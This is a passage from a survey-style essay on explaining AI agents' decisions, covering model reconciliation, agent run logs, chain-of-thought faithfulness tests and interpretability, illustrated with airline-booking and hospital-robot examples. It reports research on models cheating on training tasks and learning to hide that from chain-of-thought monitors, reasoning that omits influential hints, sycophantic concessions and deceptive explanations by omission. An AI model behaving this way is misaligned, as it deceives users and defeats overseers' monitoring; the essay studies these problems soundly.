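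Language models can also estimate what the listener believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) objects that people who need help from a robot can't be expected to describe their whole mental model to it first. They may not realise that the robot doesn't know about some object. The paper instead uses a language model to compare the user's question with the robot's records and predict where the user's model differs from the robot's. If someone asks for a mug that isn't in the robot's database, the request makes the likely difference obvious. But the prediction can be wrong, and if a fluent answer addresses a misunderstanding the user doesn't have, the mistake may be hard to recognise.

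Corrections can also go in both directions. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that the robot and the human each supply what the other is missing. It also proposes an experiment to measure whether their models become more accurate as well as more alike. That is the right distinction to test, since a robot and a nurse could agree on a wrong map. However, the method covers only cases where both models are correct but incomplete, not the harder case of a disagreement where one model is mistaken and neither party knows which.

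In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI", which would answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" Their example is a program that recommends changing a patient's dose of a medicine. A nurse can't learn from SHAP scores for age, blood pressure and kidney function why the change is sensible for this patient, but a language model could relate the change to medical knowledge and adjust its wording to the nurse's training. They interviewed six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts, and derived ten design principles, which they illustrated with mock-ups.

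The need to fit explanations to listeners' beliefs is real, but what Meske and colleagues describe is often closer to a justification than to an explanation. A language model could give the nurse an excellent medical reason for the new dose when the program recommended it because of a mistyped weight. Meske and colleagues favour "contextual plausibility over exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate", and present their approach as a complement to existing methods. They also ask how designers can keep such explanations faithful. In the case of the mistyped weight, a plausible account would be worse than none, because it would discourage the nurse from checking.

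### Telling people what they will accept

A speaker can adapt an explanation to the listener and still be honest. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague, and both accounts can be true. The danger is that a system that predicts what will satisfy people can use that prediction to decide what to tell them.

The original version of model reconciliation requires every correction to be true in the robot's model, which prevents outright falsehood. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a planner without this requirement could deceive people with explanations it knew to be false, and later researchers built planners that do. The 2020 survey also warns that explanations learned from users' reactions may be "whatever users find to be satisfying" instead of the truth. That risk depends on the design. In the version Sreedharan and colleagues describe, the program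 can choose only among true facts about the robot, so it can mislead people by leaving facts out but not by making them up.

Omission alone can do a good deal of harm. Suppose the nurse doesn't know that the robot can't open fire doors, and wrongly believes that the short corridor is closed for cleaning. The robot's long route then looks optimal to the nurse, so the minimally complete explanation is empty. The next day the nurse may send the robot down the short corridor with an urgent delivery. A monotonic explanation would have mentioned the doors, because the route would stop making sense to the nurse once they learned that the corridor was open. The extra length and computing time seem worthwhile when people will rely on the robot again.

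A different risk in conversation is that the explainer will accept a mistaken challenge, which the protocol of Madumal and colleagues allows. In the railway game, the assistant changed its prediction because the opponent had looked at El Paso, but a language model might have agreed simply because the player objected. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings can reward agreement. A listener can't easily tell whether a concession is based on evidence or politeness.

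The best protection is probably the design in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, where one program determines what is true of the plan and the language model only finds out what the listener wants to know and words the answer. The language model can still distort the result, so the system should compare the final wording with the formal explanation. Developers could also pose as two listeners with opposite expectations and ask the system the same question. It may tell a nurse who thinks the corridor is closed about the doors, and tell a nurse who already knows about the doors that the corridor is open. But it shouldn't tell both nurses that their expectations were correct.

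## Explaining what a language-model agent did

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its actions. The model receives a goal in ordinary words, picks an action such as searching a database, reads the result, and then picks the next action, continuing until it stops. It may also write notes or reasoning along the way.

Suppose an airline uses an agent like this to change bookings. A customer asks it to move their flight home from Friday to Sunday, as long as the change costs less than $100 in total.

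| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the booking | Flight home on Friday, two passengers |
| 2 | Searched for Sunday flights | One flight, with a change fee of $60 per passenger |
| 3 | Wrote a note for itself | "Sunday flight available, fee $60" |
| 4 | Changed the booking | Confirmed, $120 charged |

The customer asks why the agent spent $120. The agent paid at step 4 but made the mistake at step 3, when it left "per passenger" out of its note.

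Older methods have trouble with this question. LIME and SHAP explain how one input led to one output. SHAP might show that the $60 in the note counted in favour of paying at step 4, but the customer would still not know how that figure got into the note. A BDI agent could look up the beliefs and goals its programmers built in, but a language model has no programmed list of reasons to look up. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) adds that small errors early in a plan can spread to the steps that depend on them, and that many systems divide the work among several agents with a shared memory.

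To explain the charge, the airline can study the record of the run, ask the agent, or examine the network inside it.

### The record of the run

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe formally how explaining an agent differs from explaining a prediction. A predictor computes y = f(x), and an explanation concerns one input x and one output y. An agent produces a trajectory:

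τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, including its memory and plans, a_t is the action it takes, and o_t is what it observes afterwards. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory. In the airline example, paying was sensible given the note.

They propose giving explanations of both kinds in a "Minimal Explanation Packet" with three parts:

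- The artifact is the explanation that a person reads. For the customer, it might be a short account of how the faulty note led to the payment.
- The evidence is the material behind it, such as the customer's request, the search result, the note and the payment record.
- The checks are signs of whether the explanation is reliable, such as whether the agent does the same thing when the airline replays the run.

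Chaduvula and colleagues then compared explanations of predictions with explanations of agents' runs. For predictions, they trained two classifiers to tell information technology job adverts from other adverts, and tested whether the ranking of important words stayed the same when they altered the data slightly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order doesn't change, was 0.86 for a simple model based on word counts and 0.61 for a neural network.

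The agent experiment used logs from 50 airline customer-service tasks in the TAU-bench benchmark. GPT-5 read each log without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Flagged in failed runs | Flagged in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Acting against the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Not keeping to a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |
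| Not noticing or recovering from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

Losing track of the state, as happened in the note about the fee, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs flagged for this error and 73.5% of the runs without the flag. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs, perhaps because agents can often recover from it.

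The percentages correspond to small counts, 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. The pattern also didn't appear in the second benchmark, AssistantBench, where agents look things up on the web. Only two of those 33 runs succeeded, and GPT-5 flagged one of the two, and 45% of the failures, for losing track of the state. It flagged the wrong choice of tool in 15 failed runs and neither successful one, and Chaduvula and colleagues call this kind of failure decisive. But if the flag had nothing to do with success, there would still be about a 29% chance that neither successful run was flagged.

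All of these results depend on GPT-5's flags being correct. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as the judge makes the labels somewhat subjective.

They also tried SHAP on the airline runs. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no entries, one for each kind of mistake, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. SHAP ranked acting against the goal as the most influential entry, followed by losing track of the state. They conclude that such rankings can summarise many runs but can't locate what went wrong in a particular run. This is true, but the experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because the six entries contain no information about individual steps. They didn't measure how often the flags located the right step. The 0.86 doesn't measure accuracy either, since a stable ranking can still be wrong.

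To find out whether the note caused the overcharge, the airline could correct the note to "$120 in total" and restart the agent from there. This would be an intervention in Woodward's sense. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so the airline would have to run the agent many times with each version of the note and compare how often it paid. Chaduvula and colleagues say the software they used to analyse the logs offers little support for experiments like this.

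The record is also less useful if the agent didn't write a note. The log would then show only a search followed by a payment, and a reader couldn't tell from the log alone whether the agent misread the fee or forgot the customer's limit.

### The agent's own words

The customer could ask the agent, which might reply, "I took $60 to be the fee for the whole booking." That may be true, but the model writes the reply after the event and could write the same sentence if it had actually forgotten the limit.

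Reasoning that the model writes before it acts, called a chain of thought, is better evidence. The model reads its own text, so the text can affect what it does. For example, a model that works out a sum in writing can use the intermediate results. But a model can also write a convincing argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, list four conditions that a chain of thought must meet to be a faithful explanation:

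- Causal relevance: the steps matter to the answer, so the model wouldn't give the same answer if someone replaced a step with its opposite.
- Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning, and the reasoning isn't a rationalisation of an answer that the model reached for other reasons.
- Completeness: the text includes all the critical causes, though it needn't describe every internal calculation.
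- Soundness: the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness shouldn't be one of the four conditions. If an agent charged the customer $120 because it misread the fee, a faithful account has to include the misreading. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

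Barez and colleagues take one of their examples from research by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Lindsey's team found one set of features in the network for adding something near 36 to something near 60, much like a lookup table, and another for calculating the sum. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. Barez and colleagues call this account incomplete because it leaves out the lookup.

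### Testing stated reasons with hints

Researchers can rarely look inside a model this closely, so they often test faithfulness from outside by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced it.
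4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In an early test of this kind, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) used the order of the options as the hint. They arranged the examples in each prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the order.

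In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a larger version of the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. This rate varied with the kind of hint. Across models, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relationship to model size.

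| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency or authority. A user who mentions an expert's opinion when asking for advice may therefore get back an argument that seems independent but reaches the same conclusion as the expert.

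DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young thinks the rate was higher partly because the new hints were more explicit, and the model and the standard for acknowledging a hint may also have differed. Young's higher figures therefore don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025.

The results depend heavily on that standard. Young's main figures come from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any answer containing certain key phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to three other language models. With the second method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the first. A likely reason is that models often mention the professor and then give other grounds for agreeing.

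Young also searched for keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer, which is often all that users see. By this rougher measure, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the hint, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Showing suppression would require comparing how often answers mention hints with how often they mention other equally important reasons.

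### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A network does many calculations at once, and any readable account has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving the models more computation when they answered raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

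The test compares two runs that differ only in the hint, so if the model chose B with the hint and A without it, the hint made the difference. An explanation that omits the hint can be accurate about the other causes, but it doesn't answer the question "Why B rather than A?" The exception is when the answer would have changed anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that even removing a comma can change a model's output.

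Another kind of test alters the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, and the model still answered 12. Barez and colleagues take this as evidence that the step had little effect. But they also describe research showing that when one route through a network is blocked, another can take over. So the model may have used the step even though it could have answered without it, just as Suzy's rock broke a bottle that Billy's would have broken anyway. The test can also make a step seem more important than it was, because the edited reasoning may be so unlike anything the model would write that its strangeness alone changes the answer.

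These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Using explanations to predict behaviour

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, such as one about an older patient, first without the explanation and then with it.

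They measured the benefit as a share of the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for "normalized simulatability gain". If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. On 7,000 pairs of questions, NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across models. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

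Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It chose not to steer, and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered, so the stated principle couldn't have been its whole reason.

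When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people being compared differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts and weren't mainly hiding bias.

Models' explanations of themselves were also more useful than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is some evidence that a model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks.

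This test is better than the hint test for someone who wants to know how a model will treat the next patient. But an explanation, like a surrogate, can predict well by relying on something that usually accompanies the real cause. Each question also involved only one decision, so the results may not carry over to agents that take many steps.

### When written reasoning can be relied on

Chains of thought are probably more faithful on hard tasks, where a model needs to write down intermediate steps to get the answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that written reasoning could reveal when a model was cheating on its training tasks. But when they rewarded models for reasoning that looked innocent to a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. A developer who wants to use a model's reasoning as evidence should therefore not train the model to make that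 reasoning look good. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) expect written reasoning to become less informative, because models are getting better at solving hard problems without it.

Many researchers rely on chains of thought without testing whether they are faithful. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought, and found that 21.7% had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. In medicine, the figure was 14 of 35 papers. They think people can keep using chains of thought, but want anyone who presents one as an explanation to report how they tested it.

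### Reading beliefs and goals from the network

If the airline's agent wrote nothing down, or wrote something untrue, its internal activity might still show what went wrong. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to describe this activity in terms of propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Chalmers proposes building a "thought logging" system that would list an AI system's most important attitudes as they change. For the airline's agent, part of the log might read:

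- Goal: the customer flies on Sunday for less than $100.
- Judgement, with probability 0.9: the change costs $60 in total.
- Goal: make the change.

A different log could show the agent making the same payment for another reason. The agent could have judged correctly that the change cost $120 but had the goal of getting the customer home on Sunday at any price. The airline would want to know whether the agent misjudged the cost or had this goal, because better notes would fix only the first problem.

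Chalmers points out that a list of active concepts wouldn't be enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". It also matters whether a system believes a war has started or has the goal of starting one. To explain an action, the log would also have to show which attitudes led to which others, an extension that Chalmers calls "reason logging".

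Philosophers have mostly tried to work out people's attitudes from their behaviour, as in Dennett's intentional stance. The airline could do the same with further tests, such as giving the agent a booking for one passenger with a $120 fee. An agent that ignores spending limits would probably pay, while one that had only misread "per passenger" would probably refuse. David Lewis proposed working out a person's attitudes from all the physical facts about them, including facts about the brain. Nobody can collect all those facts about a person, but the developers of an AI system have nearly all the corresponding facts about its network.

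Researchers still need a way to infer a system's beliefs from facts about its internal workings. Chalmers describes two principles that many theories of mental content share. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that activates mainly in response to cats may represent cats. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, so if amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats, that also suggests the unit represents cats.

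Kenneth Li and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in a study of a network that plays the board game Othello. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activity, to tell whether a given square held a black tile. When they altered the activity to correspond to a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The network therefore seems to have represented the state of the board.

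Existing methods are a long way from producing a full thought log, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Researchers have to train a separate probe for each statement, using cases where they already know whether it is true, so probes can't find a belief nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders can reveal unexpected concepts, but they don't generally show how the concepts combine. The features for "fee" and "limit" might both be active whether the agent judged the fee to be above or below the limit. Goals are even harder to identify, because most of these methods are meant to detect something like belief, and researchers rarely have an independent way of knowing what a network's goals are.

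Methods that change a model's beliefs can also be less thorough than they look. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when researchers asked the edited model which tower Rome has, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. One would expect it to do so if it really believed the tower was there.

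### Objections to ascribing beliefs and goals

The most obvious objection is that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that we can define attitudes more broadly, so that they don't require a mind. In that sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it. Saying that an agent has goals then claims much less, but it is enough to explain the charge. The airline needs to know whether a state that stood for "$60 in total" led to the payment, not whether the agent has a mind.

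Others object that we could in principle explain everything an AI system does in terms of its computations alone. Chalmers accepts this, but replies that people would struggle to understand such an explanation, and that it would leave out patterns that hold across many different computations. For instance, an agent that has misjudged a price may act on the mistake in many different ways, and its false belief about the price explains all of them.

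Language models often answer the same question differently when someone rephrases it. Chalmers suggests that the model then makes different judgements at different times. If so, "The agent believes that fees are per booking" could be a poor explanation even if the agent judged this fee to be for the whole booking. A thought log would have to record when the agent made each judgement, and the agent might not make the same judgement in the next run.

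Many philosophers think that what a mental state is about also depends on the system's surroundings. A state might represent the number 60 even if nothing in the network determines that it stands for the fee on this flight. Chalmers suggests including relevant facts about the environment in the interpretation. For an agent, the record of the run already contains many of these facts, such as the search result the model had just read.

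### Training models to report their own computations

A model might also learn to describe its internal activity in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of example explanations produced with existing interpretability methods. The explanations covered what a model's internal features represent, how its activations affect one another, and which words in the input influenced the output. The trained models could answer some new questions of these kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than another model trained to explain it, even when the other was much more capable. Like the results of Mayne and colleagues, this suggests that models have some privileged access to their own workings.

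This kind of training might make models better at reporting hints, since a hint is part of the input. But the models learn to reproduce the results of the methods that supplied the examples, so they are likely to learn any errors those methods make. None of the three kinds of explanation is directly about the model's goals.

### What an agent should show its user

Few customers want to read a log or study a network. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose that agents give their users three kinds of explanation:

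- Action-process explanations show what the agent did or plans to do, in what order and why, and which agent performed each step if there are several.
- Uncertainty explanations show what the agent assumed, which sources it relied on and where the result is most likely to be wrong.
- Coordination explanations show how several agents divided the work, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements.

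Coordination matters because people may trust a result more when several agents agree on it. Suppose the airline adds a second agent to approve payments. If that agent reads only the first agent's note, it will also conclude that the fee is $60, so its approval should give the customer no extra confidence.

Jang and Sundar also warn against showing users too much. ChatGPT's agent mode displays its actions as it works, but they think it shows more steps than users can review. They suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when. Their position paper has no new experiments, and they call for more user studies to find out which explanations protect people best.

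They recommend explaining the plan before the agent carries it out, especially when a mistake would be costly. This could have prevented the overcharge, but only if the confirmation request took the total directly from the airline's booking system. If the agent had written the request from its own note, it would have asked the customer to approve a $60 fee, and the customer would have agreed.

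## How the agent-based frameworks differ on one case

The airline's agent misread a correct search result. An agent can also read its inputs correctly and still choose badly because one of them is false. The accounts of explanation differ in how well they handle this second kind of failure.

Suppose a hospital robot sets off at 10:01 with medicine that a ward needs by 10:10. It knows four routes.

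| Route | Time | Patients on the route? | Can the robot use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 4 minutes | No | Yes, but a status service wrongly reports that the lift is out of order |
| Side passage | 6 minutes | No | No, because the door is 80 cm wide and the robot needs 90 cm |
| Ward corridor | 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Service corridor | 12 minutes | No | Yes |

The robot prefers any route without patients to any route with them, and otherwise takes the fastest. It therefore takes the service corridor and arrives at 10:13, three minutes late. A nurse who came up in the lift at 10:00 asks why it went the long way round. The nurse knows that the robot avoids patients, but not that it needs a 90 cm door.

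### Five explanations of the same delay

An engineer could build a readable surrogate by fitting a small decision tree to the robot's last 200 trips. The tree might read: "If the status service reports that the lift is working, the robot takes the lift. If not, it takes the service corridor when there are patients in the ward corridor, and the ward corridor when there are none." This is true and covers the robot's behaviour in general. But it leaves out the side passage, because a tree fitted to past choices can only include factors that varied, and the door was equally narrow on every trip.

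If the robot is a BDI agent, it can cite its goal, beliefs and preference: "I wanted to deliver the medicine. I believed that the lift was out of order and that the side passage was too narrow for me. I preferred the service corridor to the ward corridor." If the nurse asks specifically about the lift, Winikoff's algorithm again includes irrelevant factors, here the door and the preference. The formal definition also attaches a time to each belief, so an engineer could find out when the robot came to believe that the lift was broken and then look for the source of that belief.

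Model reconciliation starts from what the nurse believes. If the robot corrects only the belief about the lift, the nurse will expect it to use the side passage, and if it corrects only the belief about the door, the nurse will still expect it to use the lift. The shortest complete explanation therefore corrects both: "The lift is out of order, and I need a door at least 90 cm wide." The nurse can use the fact about the door tomorrow, but the statement about the lift is false because the robot's model is wrong.

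Strictly, the correction describes what the robot's model contains. "My information is that the lift is out of order" would be accurate and would make it easier for the nurse to spot the mistake. If the nurse had seen the same false report, the explanation would mention only the width of the door.

Chakraborti and colleagues note that a listener could negotiate instead of accepting a correction, perhaps to change the robot's model, but they leave that to further dialogue. In a dialogue, the robot might first say that the lift was out of order. The nurse objects, "I came up in it at ten." The robot replies that it relied on the status service, which may have been wrong. The nurse then asks about the side passage and learns about the door. The exchange reveals the error only because the nurse happened to have used the lift.

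A language model could hold this conversation. However, *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), which concerns robots controlled by branching structures of conditions and actions, warns that a language model's explanation is not guaranteed to match the robot's reasoning. It also cites a user study in which people found language models' explanations harder to understand and less trustworthy than ones built from templates.

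The log of the run would show the relevant step: "At 10:01 the status service reported that the lift was out of order, and the robot planned its route accordingly." But it wouldn't show that the report was false. The log-based check that Chaduvula and colleagues used would probably find nothing wrong, because the robot kept track of what it had been told and followed a sensible plan. They also recommend flagging differences between what an agent says and does, but this robot's words and actions agree. To find the error, somebody has to compare the log with an independent source, such as the lift's own controller.

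### Causes of the delay and the people asking

These explanations can all be true together, as long as the robot doesn't state as a fact that the lift is out of order. Each gives a different cause of the same delay, and changing any one of them would have got the medicine there on time.

| Change | Route taken | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | Service corridor | 10:13 |
| The status service reports correctly | Lift | 10:05 |
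| The side passage has a 90 cm door | Side passage | 10:07 |
| The robot has no preference about patients | Ward corridor | 10:09 |

By this test, the report, the door and the preference all caused the delay, but only the report was an error. The table can't show that the report was an error, because calling something an error also requires a standard, in this case that status reports should be true.

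The nurse mainly needs to know whether to send the robot on the next urgent delivery. The dialogue helps most with this decision, because the nurse learns about the door and can challenge the claim about the lift. The correction to the nurse's model is quicker, but it might lead the nurse to tell colleagues that the lift is broken.

The engineer needs the robot's belief and the log entry that produced it in order to trace the fault to the status service. The decision tree would be more useful for checking whether a software update had changed the robot's routes in general.

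An investigator would want the log, the controller's record and the preference. Someone who looked only at the false report could miss that the hospital had set the robot to avoid patients even when this delayed urgent medicine. That may be a good policy, but the person who chose it should be able to defend it.

### The accounts side by side

| | Readable surrogate | Beliefs, goals and preferences | Model reconciliation | Dialogue | Record of the run |
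|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Choices in general, or near one case | One action | A whole plan | Whatever the listener asks about | A whole run |
| Where the reasons come from | A model fitted to past choices | The agent's program | Differences between the agent's model and the listener's | Any of the other accounts | Logged inputs, states and actions |
| Who supplies the foil | Whoever picks another branch of the tree | The questioner; otherwise the program considers every valid foil | The listener's model, which implies a better plan | The listener, through questions and objections | The analyst, by choosing a run to compare |
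| What it assumes about the listener | Can read the surrogate | Understands actions in terms of reasons | Has a known model and plans as well as the agent | Will ask and object | Has the time and skill to study a log |
| What makes it correct | Its outputs match the agent's | The agent used these reasons when it chose | The corrections agree with the agent's model and make the plan optimal | The answers meet the standard of the account that supplied them | The log is accurate and the step made a difference |
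| How it fails | Omits causes that never varied, or picks up a false one | Reports a false belief without flagging it | Passes the agent's errors on to the listener | Nobody objects, or the agent gives in to a bad objection | Shows where an input arrived but not whether it was true |

The most important disagreement is in the row on correctness. "The lift is out of order, and I need a door at least 90 cm wide" passes the test for model reconciliation, but an investigator who knew the lift was working would reject it.

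### Asking why, who, what, when and how

Rosenfeld and Richardson compare explanations using five questions: why people need the explanation, who it is for, what kind of interpretation it rests on, when to give it and how to evaluate it. They distinguish regular users (here, the nurse), expert users (the engineer) and external entities such as regulators (the investigator).

The table leaves out timing. All five explanations came after the delay. If the robot had told the nurse at 10:01 that it was taking the service corridor because the lift was broken, the nurse could have corrected it before it set off.

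To answer the "how" question, Rosenfeld and Richardson propose a single score that combines a system's goals, such as faithfulness and the user's understanding. Each goal gets a grade from 0 to 1 and a weight for its importance, and the weights add up to 1:

Utility = (weight₁ × grade₁) × (weight₂ × grade₂) × …

The weights in this formula can't change which explanation ranks highest, because for a given set of goals they multiply every explanation's score by the same amount. Suppose the robot's dialogue gets 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.9 for understanding, while the log gets 1.0 and 0.4. The dialogue scores higher, 0.45 to 0.40 before weighting, and still ranks first if an investigator gives faithfulness nine times as much weight as understanding. Using the weights as exponents would fix this. With weights of 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.1 for understanding, the log would score 0.91 and the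 dialogue 0.53.

Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork*, start from the user's work instead. Their "explanation space" has five parts: the user's mental model, the user's thought processes, the interface, the part of the system that explains, and the AI's own process. They recommend observing and interviewing people at work before deciding what to explain, and are trying this in aircraft maintenance. On a ward, such a study might find that nurses mostly want a new arrival time. Cabour and colleagues describe explainability as a situated interaction between a user and a system. That fits the nurse's needs well, but some facts, such as whether the lift was working, are the same for every user.

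### The Explanation Ontology

In computer science, an ontology is a machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) presents one built to help designers decide which explanations a system should offer. It defines nine types of explanation, each with a typical question and "sufficiency conditions" that an explanation must meet to count as that type. Six of the types fit the robot easily.

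| Type | Question about the robot | What the explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Why the service corridor rather than the lift? | The facts behind the choice and behind the alternative |
| Counterfactual | What if the service had reported that the lift was working? | A different set of inputs and the resulting choice |
| Trace-based | What steps led to this route? | A record of the steps |
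| Contextual | What about the situation prompted this route? | Information beyond the explicit inputs |
| Case-based | When else has the robot gone this way? | A similar earlier case that had an explanation |
| Everyday | Why does it make sense to avoid patients? | An account that fits the listener's general knowledge |

The other three are scientific explanations, which cite research; statistical explanations, which cite frequencies; and simulation-based explanations, which show what would happen if someone followed the system's advice.

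In the ontology, one request can call for several types of explanation. Chari and colleagues worked with three diabetes specialists on a system for supporting treatment decisions, and found that everyday or contextual explanations were needed more than half the time. But an everyday explanation, such as "Avoiding patients is safer", may be only a justification.

The sufficiency conditions also don't guarantee that an explanation is true. The robot's claim that the lift was out of order can form part of a contrastive explanation even if it is false, because the ontology only checks that facts are given for both alternatives. Chari and colleagues tested the ontology on five questions that a designer might ask, such as which components a scientific explanation needs. The test shows that designers can look up useful information, but not that the resulting explanations help anyone.

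*MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a third version of the ontology, which has grown to fifteen types, and uses it to match a user's question to a type of explanation, a method that can produce it and a template for wording it. For the nurse's question about the lift, the program would ideally choose a contrastive explanation, but it would still need accurate information about the lift.

### Generation, communication and reception

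Some of these accounts may simply describe different parts of the same job. Anjomshoae and colleagues adopt an earlier division of explanation into three phases, and break these down into nine tasks:

- Generation (tasks 1–4): the agent starts from its behaviour, identifies what is relevant, works out the reasons and combines them into an explanation.
- Communication (task 5): it chooses a channel and a form, such as speech, text or coloured lights.
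- Reception (tasks 6–9): the listener understands the explanation and compares it with what they expected. The agent updates its model of what the listener knows, and uses this knowledge later.

They add a loop from reception back to generation, because one message may not be enough. Researchers have paid less attention to reception than the diagram might suggest, and only 16% of the papers they reviewed adapted explanations to the user. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) drew on 58 papers, mostly surveys, to list open problems in the field. The roadmap described here was the only one they cited under explainable agency.

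The accounts fit the phases fairly well. The surrogate, the robot's beliefs and the log can all supply material for generation. Model reconciliation selects what a particular listener needs to hear, and a dialogue covers communication and reception. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) supports this view by observing that an explanation designed for users can depend on several explanations of the underlying model. Similarly, *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) argues that explanations must fit users' understanding, serve their practical needs and trace the system's reasoning, and that none of these is enough alone.

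The loop in the roadmap returns only to generating an explanation, which isn't enough for this robot. If the nurse objects and the robot only generates another explanation, it will start from the same false belief. The objection should prompt it to check the lift and correct its model of the hospital.

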